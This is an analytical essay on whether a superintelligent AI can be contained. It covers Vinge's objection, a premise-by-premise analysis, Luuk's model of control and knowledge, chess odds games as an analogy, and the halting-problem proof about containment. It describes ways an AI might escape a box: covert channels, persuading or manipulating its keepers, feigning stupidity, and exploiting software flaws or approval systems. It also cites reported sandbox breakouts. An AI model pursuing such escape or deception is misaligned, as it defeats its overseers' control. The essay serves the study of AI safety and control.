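# Can a Superintelligent AI Be Contained? The Objection to AI Boxing and What It Leaves Unsettled

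## Containing an AI, and the objection that it cannot be done

Containment, or boxing, means restricting an AI's connections to the world to limit what it can affect, whatever its goals are. It is a proposal for developers who have a powerful AI but do not know whether they can trust it.

The simplest container is a computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no control over machinery. The AI can put text on a screen, and one person reads it and can type a reply. Suppose the AI has a goal that would be disastrous if it were free to pursue it. From inside the room, it cannot move money, copy itself to another machine or order laboratory supplies. It can do harm only through its text and the person who reads it.

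A channel is any route by which a contained AI can affect or inform the outside world. The screen is the channel the designers meant to provide, but there may also be covert channels, which they did not intend. For example, the time the computer takes over a calculation can carry information to anyone who measures it. A keeper is someone who deals with a contained AI and has some power over its confinement. The person at the screen is a keeper, because they could unlock the door and plug in a network cable.

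An oracle is a contained AI that may only answer its keeper's questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* and found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. A more ordinary container is a sandbox, a restricted software environment in which developers run an AI or some other untrusted program. Developers can combine measures like these. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, list several more, including wiping the AI's memory at intervals and running it inside a virtual world where any hostile intentions would show first.

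Alignment, by contrast, means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In the locked room, alignment would change what the AI tries to achieve with its text, while containment limits what the text can bring about. Developers would not need to contain an AI they knew was perfectly aligned, and a perfect container would be safe whatever the goals of the AI inside it. Since they can count on neither, they may well want some of both. The mathematician I. J. Good made the case for alignment before the field had a name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on machines that design better machines, Good (1959) wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings".

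The usual objection to containment concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The objection is that a superintelligence will get out because its mind is far better than those of the people who built and guard the box. This argument depends on the capability gap, which is how far an AI exceeds the people and tools that contain it. The gap would be enormous for a superintelligence, while a chess program in the locked room has no advantage in any skill that would help it get out.

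### From Turing's off switch to Vinge's prisoner

People discussed how to control clever machines long before anyone had built one. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing. Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines "in a subservient position" by a basic method, cutting the power at well-chosen moments, and he said that humanity ought to feel humbled even if this worked.

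Good returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opened by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

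Writers who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as a Gizmodo article points out, even though the condition introduces the problem of control. Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, but only a machine that was already cooperative would do so honestly, and the passage offers no plan for a machine that is not docile.

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they would threaten the human position. He proposed surrounding them with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use them safely. This account comes from an opponent, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described the proposal as Good's machine with some caution added. The plan would not require the machine to be docile, because its keepers would use only the results they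 judged to be safe.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He supported this with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house, with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of your own time, you could think of "helpful advice" for them that would incidentally set you free.

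At a ratio of a million to one, ten years for the prisoner are about five minutes for the masters. A master who spends one minute reading a message leaves the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next one. Taken literally, these figures mean the masters would have read only a handful of messages by the time the prisoner got out. Vinge may not have meant them so exactly, and he could have allowed far more time without weakening the story. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks outside would give it more than fifty thousand years of thought.

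The prisoner in the story is also no cleverer than the reader. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of better quality. He could not describe the strong kind precisely, but he expected the difference to be profound, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. His case against confinement depends only on the advantage in speed, and any advantage in quality would be additional.

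A slightly different version of the paper appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* later in 1993, and there the ending has changed. The prisoner of Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, no longer gets free by giving advice and simply finds "a way to escape". In the symposium paper the way out runs through the masters, who act on something the prisoner has told them. The magazine wording leaves the route open, so that it covers a faulty lock as well as a gullible master. Later versions of the objection use both routes. Bloom and Multicore divide the whole problem of boxing along the same line, into preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from persuading someone to let it out. (The second of these is the subject of the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.)

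Vinge replied separately to the other half of Drexler's proposal, the rules. He took these to be built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machines. Vinge treated built-in rules as a kind of confinement, but in the terms used above they belong with alignment, because they shape what the machine is disposed to do. His objection about lost ability also applies to physical boxes, which limit what a machine can do.

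People still raise the objection, and with more urgency than in 1993. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken out of their sandboxes, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told reporters at a conference in Las Vegas that he did not believe people could keep control of such systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He expected the systems to become better at escaping as they get smarter. The same day, he said of cyberattacks in general that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once.

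At the same conference a year earlier, Hinton had stressed persuasion. Egan (2025), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reported his warning that future AI systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The two comparisons match Vinge's two endings, in which the AI either finds a gap that nobody thought of or gets a person to let it out.

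### The argument in numbered form

Neither Vinge nor Hinton set the objection out as a series of premises. Written out in full, it has three of them and a conclusion:

- P1. A superintelligence far exceeds its keepers at finding flaws and at persuasion.
- P2. Every usable container has flaws, technical or human.
- P3. Such a system will find and use one of these flaws before its keepers can stop it.
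- C1. Therefore, no usable container holds a superintelligence.

The word "usable" excludes trivial containers. A computer that nobody switches on can contain any AI, and perhaps so can one sealed in concrete with no output, but neither is useful to its owners. A usable container has to let out something people want, so it needs at least one channel with a person or a machine at the other end. In the locked room, the screen and the keeper make the container usable, and they are also the obvious places to look for a flaw.

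The "flaws" in P2 can be technical or human. A technical flaw is a fault in the hardware or software, such as a covert channel or a mistake in the program meant to isolate the AI. A human flaw lies in the AI's keepers, who may be tired, ambitious, frightened or kind. P2 requires only one flaw of either kind in a container, so showing that the software is sound would not refute it.

C1 follows from P2 and P3 alone. If every usable container has a flaw, and a superintelligence will always use one in time to escape, then no usable container holds it. P1 is in the argument as the main reason for believing P3, but one can accept P1 and still doubt P3, because being far better than the keepers at finding flaws does not by itself guarantee success against a particular container within a particular time. P3 also includes a claim about speed, in the words "before its keepers can stop it". Turing's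 off switch would be relevant to that claim, and so is Vinge's choice of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the people holding the switch.

All of this assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. Vinge thought that likely, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But when Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, shared a stage with Hinton in August 2026, he objected to the story of AI as a separate species that could take over the world (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). Ng saw no plausible way for AI to match human knowledge of context for many decades. If he is right, C1 describes something a long way off, but that would not make C1 false, since P1 to P3 concern what a superintelligence would do if there were one.

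### The further step to giving up on containment

People often hear C1 as advice: if a box cannot hold a superintelligence, there is no sense in working on boxes. That is a second conclusion, and it does not follow from the first. To reach it, the argument needs two more premises:

- P4. Containment that can fail is worthless.
- P5. Superintelligence is the only AI worth containing.
- C2. Therefore, containment is not worth pursuing.

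With these added, the conclusion follows. Any container is meant either for a superintelligence or for something weaker. By P5, there is no point in building a container for something weaker. By C1, a usable container for a superintelligence will fail, and by P4, a container that can fail has no value. Unusable containers can be excluded because their owners could simply have not built the AI.

Without P4, the conclusion does not follow. Even if the AI in the locked room is a superintelligence and will certainly get out eventually, the room might still delay it by a month, or force it to make attempts that the keeper notices and reports. This is partial containment, which can fail but makes harm rarer, slower, smaller or easier to detect. C1 could be true whether partial containment is worth a great deal or very little.

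Removing P5 has a similar effect. Suppose the contained AI is dangerous but no better, or only slightly better, than its keepers at finding flaws. P1 does not apply to this AI, which removes the main reason to expect it to escape, and C1 does not apply to it either. A container that would fail to hold a superintelligence might hold this AI for years.

There are reasons for both premises. P4 draws on the thought that the first failure could also be the last. Hinton expressed this thought in an interview with The Guardian in the autumn of 2026. Common Dreams, summarising the interview in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, reported his warning that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Hinton was talking about AI takeover as such and did not call fallible containment worthless, but it is easy to see why someone might if a single escape would be irreversible.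 Armstrong and his co-authors judged instead that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, a judgement that cannot be right if P4 is true.

The idea of an intelligence explosion supports P5. If machines improve themselves as fast as Good imagined, AI might go from harmless to superintelligent with almost no intermediate stage. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them saying afterwards, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" He thought the human era might be over within a month or two, or even a day or two. Then there would be hardly any time when an AI was both dangerous enough to need a box and weak enough for the box to hold.

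Writers on the subject tend to leave these two premises unstated. After dismissing confinement, Vinge asks how bad things could get if the change can be neither prevented nor confined, then turns to other approaches, such as using computers to amplify human intelligence. He does not consider a box that works only for a while, or one for a less capable machine. Bloom and Multicore report that people do not think an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability in every area, can likely be boxed in the long term, because it might be a superintelligence. That reason does not apply if the AGI is not a superintelligence. On the same page, they allow that attempts at boxing may add some safety, which amounts to accepting something close to C1 but not C2.

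Hinton's position in 2026 leaves similar room. He had given up on outthinking a superintelligence and wanted developers to make AI care about people more than about itself. Egan quoted him as saying that they might manage it "because we're still in control".

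## How much advantage greater intelligence gives

P1 is close to true by definition. Finding flaws and persuading people are both intellectual tasks, so it would be odd if a superintelligence were mediocre at them. P3 is harder to establish because it claims that the AI will find and use a flaw before its keepers can stop it, and superior skill does not guarantee success. The AI may lack the information it needs, just as a brilliant detective may never identify the culprit without access to the crime scene, the witnesses or the files.

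Broader arguments about AI often make the same inference from skill to results. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual case that AI threatens human survival in order to find gaps in it. In one version of that case, AI systems gradually gain power and resources because they are far more intelligent than people. Whether that would happen depends a good deal on what "more intelligent" means.

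### Speed, reasoning, knowledge and access

People may call an AI "smarter" than its keepers because it has any of four advantages:

- Speed: it gets through more thinking in the same time.
- Quality of reasoning: it draws better conclusions from the same information.
- Knowledge: it has more of the relevant facts.
- Access: it can do more, because it has more tools, more permissions or more people who act on what it tells them.

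A container mainly limits an AI's access. It can also limit the AI's knowledge, if the developers withhold facts about the container. It doesn't limit how well the AI reasons, and usually doesn't limit how fast. A contained superintelligence might therefore think faster and better than any living person but have less access to the building than a cleaner does. The objection works only if speed and reasoning can make up for the missing knowledge and access. Persuasion is one way they might do so, since a keeper who trusts the AI can give it knowledge and access.

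### What 2,700 years of thinking can buy

At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, an AI would have about 2,700 years of thinking time for each day that passes for its keepers. That is enough time to reread all the information it has, prove many theorems and rehearse every likely conversation with its keepers. If that information includes the design of its containment system, the AI could check the design line by line for mistakes.

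The extra time gives the prisoner no new information from outside. If the masters answer a hundred questions a day, the prisoner gets one answer for every 27 years of thinking. The questions will no doubt be very well chosen, but the prisoner still has only a hundred answers to reason from. Or suppose the door has a random twelve-digit code and the lock accepts one guess per minute of outside time. The prisoner can make 1,440 guesses in a day, with about one chance in 700 million of opening the door. Thinking for longer does not improve those odds, because a random code has no pattern to discover. If a keeper had picked the code because it was easy to remember, thinking might help a great deal.

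Vinge had a reason to expect thought to replace trial and error. Animals adapt through natural selection, which has to try each variation in the world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A superintelligence might similarly simulate what people would have to test. But a simulation is only as good as its model, and the model has to come from evidence. If a better mind needs much less evidence than people do, withholding information will not limit what it can work out for long.

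### The case for a decisive gap

The best-known argument that a better mind would need very little evidence is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change, one per second, each growing either brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit of information. The changes stop after about a month and a half and some four million bits. People work out that the bits may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have a fairly good theory of how things move in the world in the pictures, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

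Humanity gradually realizes that the senders are running this universe as a simulation and that they are not very bright. It decides to pretend to be stupid too. It studies the aliens' psychology, persuades them to connect it to their network, learns more from their published experiments than they had, and gets its own machines built in their world. The aliens never suspect anything during this process, which takes three days for them and half a billion years for humanity.

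Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He accepts that, in theory, one more bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. That limit is very generous, since twenty ideally informative bits could single out one possibility in a million, and even a short video contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky thinks people who hear that a limit exists assume it is near human performance. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

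The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence* in discussing "stunting", or deliberately limiting an AI's faculties or information. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a strong AI may infer a great deal even when it seems to have little access to information. Keepers who tell an AI nothing about themselves may still reveal a lot through the questions they ask it.

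The story makes a good case for P1 and for doubting that keeping a superintelligence ignorant will contain it for long, but its support for P3 is weaker. It assumes half a billion years of thought in three days, a ratio of about sixty billion to one, which is far higher than the ratio for Vinge's prisoner. To escape, the people in the story also need the aliens' network, experiments and laboratories as well as inference, and the aliens give them network access after about half an hour of contact. A reader could accept everything Yudkowsky says about evidence and still think that more careful aliens would have kept humanity in the box.

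### The reply about missing information

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023). In it, titotal concedes that a single image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, and that two or three might be enough to work out that there are solid objects moving in three dimensions. After that the returns shrink quickly, because each new frame mostly repeats the ones before it.

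Some questions cannot be settled by any amount of such video. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly moving closer together. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than a second apple half a metre away pulls on it. The video is equally consistent with the camera being on an accelerating spaceship, or with the ground simply exerting a constant force on everything. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish had to design an experiment with a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out moving air. The essay also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

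The two writers are partly addressing different claims. Yudkowsky said only that the AI would be considering general relativity, while titotal argued against the stronger claim that the AI would think it fairly likely. The difference matters for containment, though. An AI that lists ten thousand possible flaws in its confinement, even if one of them is real, still has to find out which one before it can escape, and that may take a test.

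Benthall (2017) made an earlier argument along these lines in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, using a model of a reasoning agent from Bayesian statistics, which describes how an agent should change its beliefs as evidence arrives. The paper argues that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own program, and that further improvement requires new data.

This should give an AI's keepers only limited comfort because, as titotal conceded, no real AI would be as short of information as one that had seen two pictures. Training on a large part of what people have written teaches an AI physics, computing and a great deal about human beings. It is more likely to lack local facts, such as which programs guard its sandbox, who is on duty and whether someone has left a cable plugged in.

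The AI could work out some of these things by reasoning. If it has a copy of the code for the program guarding it, it can look for mistakes without touching the running program. It cannot learn the building's wiring or a keeper's mood that way. P3 is therefore most plausible when a container's weak points are in software that the AI can read, and less plausible when the AI could find them only by trying things from inside, where its keepers may be watching.

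### Luuk's definitions and chain of conditions

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, put the critics' case into a more formal shape. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, complained that arguments about superintelligence tend to slide between being intelligent and knowing things. He defined three quantities separately:

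- Intelligence is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. Give two systems the same knowledge and the same computing budget, and let each propose a ranked list of hypotheses. The more intelligent system is the one whose proposals more often pass their tests, with extra credit for good proposals near the top of the list.
- Knowledge is whatever a system can look up with the access it starts with. If it has to run an experiment or break into a computer to learn something, that fact is not part of its starting knowledge.
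- Control is the set of actions a system can carry out, given its permissions, tools, physical access and authorisations.

These correspond fairly well to quality of reasoning, knowledge and access. Speed of thought is not a separate factor, because the definition of intelligence holds the computing budget fixed.

Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and writes a system's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C. IKC is what the system achieves through new discoveries, KC is what it achieves by following known procedures, and C is what it can do through control alone, like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits a powerful state. An AI with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 has a total of 0.2. Halving its intelligence reduces the total to 0.175, while halving its control reduces it to 0.1, because C appears in every term. The importance of control is therefore built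 into the formula, so the formula cannot be evidence for it. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device and does not offer it as a numerical law.

He then asks what would have to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe fast, which he takes to mean within minutes to a couple of weeks:

- T1. A superintelligence exists.
- T2. It knows enough to cause the catastrophe from the start (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
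- T3. If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4. It turns its knowledge into decisive control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5. Enough control and enough knowledge together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
- T6. It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold, together with either T2a or T3a. Escaping a box would be part of T4. Alignment matters for T6, but Luuk sets it aside by assuming that the AI would misuse its abilities.

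Luuk argues mainly against T3a. He says that Archimedes was perhaps as clever as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and observations it depended on. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence might learn a lot by reasoning alone. Luuk replies that even discoveries that begin with reasoning have to wait for confirmation, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. He accepts mathematics as an exception, but points out that a theorem gives nobody control over anything until someone uses it to build something.

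This is a reason to doubt a fast catastrophe, but Luuk is clear that slower routes remain open. P3 requires the AI to act before its keepers stop it, and it could take a year or more to do so if they noticed nothing. In Yudkowsky's story, humanity waits a million years of its own time before it can send a single reply. Much of what Luuk says about timing might not apply to an AI that can wait.

### A limit on what better choices can gain

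Luuk also derives a limit on how much faster a more intelligent agent can be. Imagine an agent choosing what to test next from a pool of options, of which a share r is productive. The agent has a skill b, between 0 and 1. With probability b, it picks the best productive option. Otherwise it picks at random, and then its chance of success is r. The chance that any one choice is productive is therefore

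p = b + (1 − b)r

An agent with this chance of success needs 1/p attempts on average to make a productive choice. Now compare a more skilled agent, with skill b1, and a less skilled one, with skill b2. If each test takes both agents the same time, the less skilled agent has to wait M times as long on average, where

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

Luuk sets b1 at 0.9 for a superintelligence and b2 at 0.1 for a "regular" agent. If one option in ten is productive, the superintelligence chooses well 91% of the time and the regular agent 19% of the time, so the ratio M is about 4.8. If half the options are productive, the figures are 95% and 55%, and M falls to about 1.7 because the regular agent often succeeds by luck. As the problem gets harder and productive options get rarer, luck helps less and M rises towards b1/b2, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it.

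The ceiling depends on the figures put into the formula. With b2 at 0.0009, the lowest skill Luuk tries, it is 1,000. Nobody knows what figure would describe a human's skill at finding flaws in a container compared with a superintelligence's. Someone who takes strong superhumanity seriously, as Vinge did with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed, would put the human figure close to zero, and then the formula allows almost any advantage. The formula also assumes that both agents choose from the same pool of flaws, but a superintelligence might think of kinds that would never occur to its keepers.

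### What the simulations add

To see how these ideas play out over many steps, Luuk simulated agents making discoveries in an artificial world. The world has 100 possible discoveries, and whether one is worth making can depend on which others the agent has already made. An agent can test some of them only after it has confirmed others. A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. In the harder settings, the agent starts with a tenth of the discoveries already made, and there are nine useless options for every real one. In some settings, ten of the discoveries that many others depend on also need approval, which makes each of their tests take 20 times as long in the digital world and five times as long in the physical one.

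Luuk ran five levels of skill through six settings, 100 times each, and measured how long each agent took to complete all the gains open to it. The average times for the regular agent and the superintelligence were as follows:

| Setting | Regular agent (skill 0.1) | Superintelligence (skill 0.9) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: most knowledge in place, no useless options added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
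| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with mandatory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with mandatory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

All the ratios stay below 9, as the formula predicts. In the easy setting, greater skill makes little difference because there is little searching to save. In the physical setting it makes a large difference, but the tests are so slow that the superintelligence still needs 979 units of time, and even an agent with perfect skill needs 902.

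Mandatory approvals reduce the superintelligence's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that approvals burden intelligent agents disproportionately, since those agents otherwise waste so little time. That is right in proportion, but in absolute terms approvals add less to the superintelligence's time (about 41 units) than to the regular agent's (about 56). Much of the fall in the ratio comes from adding similar delays to a short completion time and a long one, and the superintelligence still finishes in about a third of the time the regular agent takes.

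More importantly for containment, no agent in the simulation can get around an approval by forging one, finding a fault in the system that issues them, or talking someone into hurrying. According to the objection, a superintelligence would do these things. The simulation shows how much approvals would slow down an agent that could not get around them, but not whether a superintelligence could. It may also understate the value of approvals, because in the simulation they always arrive eventually, whereas a real keeper can refuse.

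Luuk acknowledges that this is a model, not a measurement of any AI, and calls the fixed time per test its strongest structural assumption. A real superintelligence might invent quicker tests, or design one test that answers many questions at once. He also concedes that his argument about slow experiments is weakest in purely digital settings, where an AI can try things quickly and in parallel, and escalation can be fast.

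That is a serious concession for anyone relying on a sandbox, because a sandbox is digital and the slowness of physical experiments offers little protection there. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop" by requiring a physical key, or the agreement of several people, before a system can take its most important actions. A physical key does not slow the AI's search for software flaws, but it may make those flaws less useful to the AI.

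### The universal exploitability premise

Luuk also identifies an assumption that would defeat his own recommendations, the universal exploitability premise. It states that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important powers, and that a superintelligence will find it. This is nearly P2 and P3 combined, but P2 requires only a flaw that could let the AI out, and such a flaw might give it much less than full authority over any system. Luuk accepts that if the premise is true, safety through control is ultimately futile and only alignment is left.

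He denies that the premise follows from superintelligence. To get past a system of controls quickly, an AI has to find a flaw, obtain the information and permitted actions needed to exploit it, and act before anyone takes countermeasures. Whether it can do each of these depends on the system. A flaw in network equipment is no use to an AI that cannot send anything to that equipment. A flaw that takes a month of undisturbed work to exploit may be useless in a container that the developers rebuild every week.

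Luuk is right about the logic. P1 describes the AI, while P3 describes the AI, the container and the keepers together, so no fact about the AI alone can settle P3. P3 could still be true. A defender could argue from experience that people keep finding serious flaws in software its makers believed to be sound, and that a superintelligence would search for them far better. This is a good argument about large programs with many features and users, but a weaker one about a computer that has no network hardware and outputs only one line of text a day.

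### Chess with missing pieces

Defenders of the objection often use chess to explain why they expect an escape they cannot describe. An amateur playing a grandmaster can confidently predict losing but cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would be just as strong. Similarly, keepers may have good reason to expect a superintelligence to escape without knowing how it will do so.

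The obvious reply is that chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI's keepers choose the starting position. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an essay by titotal, reports an attempt to measure how much the starting position matters. An amateur with an extra queen beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, by trading off pieces until the queen decided the game. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it assumes perfect replies and so passes up chances that would work against a human. A program trained to exploit human mistakes does far better from the same lost position.

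Such programs exist, and strong players have tested them. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has an Elo rating of more than 3,600, compared with 2,833 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report from January 2025. Special versions of Leela play at "odds", meaning they start with pieces missing. The table below combines results from that report, Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player gets about a minute in a bullet game and a few minutes in a blitz game, while a classical game can last for hours.

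| Leela starts without | Human side | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, grandmaster | Rapid and blitz | Navara won 7–3 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | Rapid and blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical | Benjamin won 4.5–3.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
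| A rook | 17 club players and masters | Classical | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A queen, while the human gives up a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Blitz | Xiong won 20–14 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Bullet | Drawn match |

The results support the reply up to a point. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated from the Jerusalem games that a player rated about 2,400 would score evenly in classical chess against an opponent missing a rook. Without that handicap, the same player would score about one point in a thousand games against a program rated 3,600, by the Elo formula, so the rook makes up for the whole difference.

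The odds games also show how easily people can misjudge the head start they need. A rook is a huge advantage between humans, yet Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, still lost heavily with it. In the 2026 challenge, Leela Chess Zero offered a prize to the first strong player to win more games than they lost with a queen against a knight. Only Xiong managed it, after several other grandmasters had tried. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game from a rook up with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program. The head start needed has also grown. Navara won in March 2024 against a version without special training for odds games, while the version that beat Liang had that training. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explained that in Leela's odds games, the best moves matter much less than creating and keeping tension, even if the program must sacrifice more material.

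Thinking time also made a large difference. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 in blitz against leading grandmasters, but at about 2,300 in the classical games in Jerusalem. The humans there had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at blitz speed. Keepers who let a contained AI set the pace of a conversation would give up a similar advantage.

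These reports come from people who work on the program, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of a larger set of online games, says that such statistics probably overstate its strength. The prize events are better evidence, since the players had a reason to try hard and the organisers watched for cheating. The scores also understate how well a keeper might do, because a keeper does not need to win. If a draw counts as holding the AI, the humans in Jerusalem succeeded in 13 of 31 games, which would still be a terrible record for containment.

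No chess program, however good, can win with only a king, because a king alone cannot checkmate. Greater skill is therefore useless from some starting positions, and P3 cannot rest on a general rule that the better mind always wins. But the developers of a usable container have to leave the AI some ways to act, which are like extra chess pieces. The container can also have flaws that give the AI pieces the developers don't know about, whereas chess players can see the whole board.

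## What can and cannot be proved about a containment system

P2 is the claim that every usable container has a flaw, technical or human. The technical half is easy to believe, but a long record of faulty software cannot show that every possible container is faulty, whereas a mathematical proof might. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) got a lot of attention in the press. Its proof is correct but addresses a different question, though the title suggests that it settles this one.

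### From the halting problem to a proof about harm

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of another program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program would then run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

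Alfonseca and his co-authors extended this result to harm. They write R for an AI's program and D for its input, which is the state of the world. In their definition, a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, which they call Harm, for telling harmful runs from harmless ones. The proof that Harm cannot exist has five steps:

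1. Suppose that Harm exists, and that it always finishes and always gives the right answer, for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. T does no harm itself, because it only computes and has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
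4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can, so Harm does not exist.

No single procedure, then, can decide for every program whether it is harmless. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. If the routine in step 2 printed a picture of a cat instead, the argument would show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it prints a cat. That would not rule out keeping cat pictures off a particular printer.

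Harm is a checker that reads the AI's program and predicts what will happen, not a barrier around the AI. The proof assumes that such barriers work, since step 3 relies on T having no contact with the outside world. The paper also introduces the problem by supposing that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly and want to know whether they can safely let it out. The theorem means that no general test could determine this. That is a good reason to keep the AI contained, but it is no reason to think that containment would fail.

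### Any program and this program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply the following month. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but denies that it makes work on AI safety pointless. It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can choose to write programs they are able to reason about.

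A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the 2021 paper's own examples has since shown. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and his co-authors noted that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved, and suggested that a superintelligence would be harder to judge than these. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable. As the paper explains, this means that the method has to grow more complex as the machines get bigger, not that any given size is out of reach.

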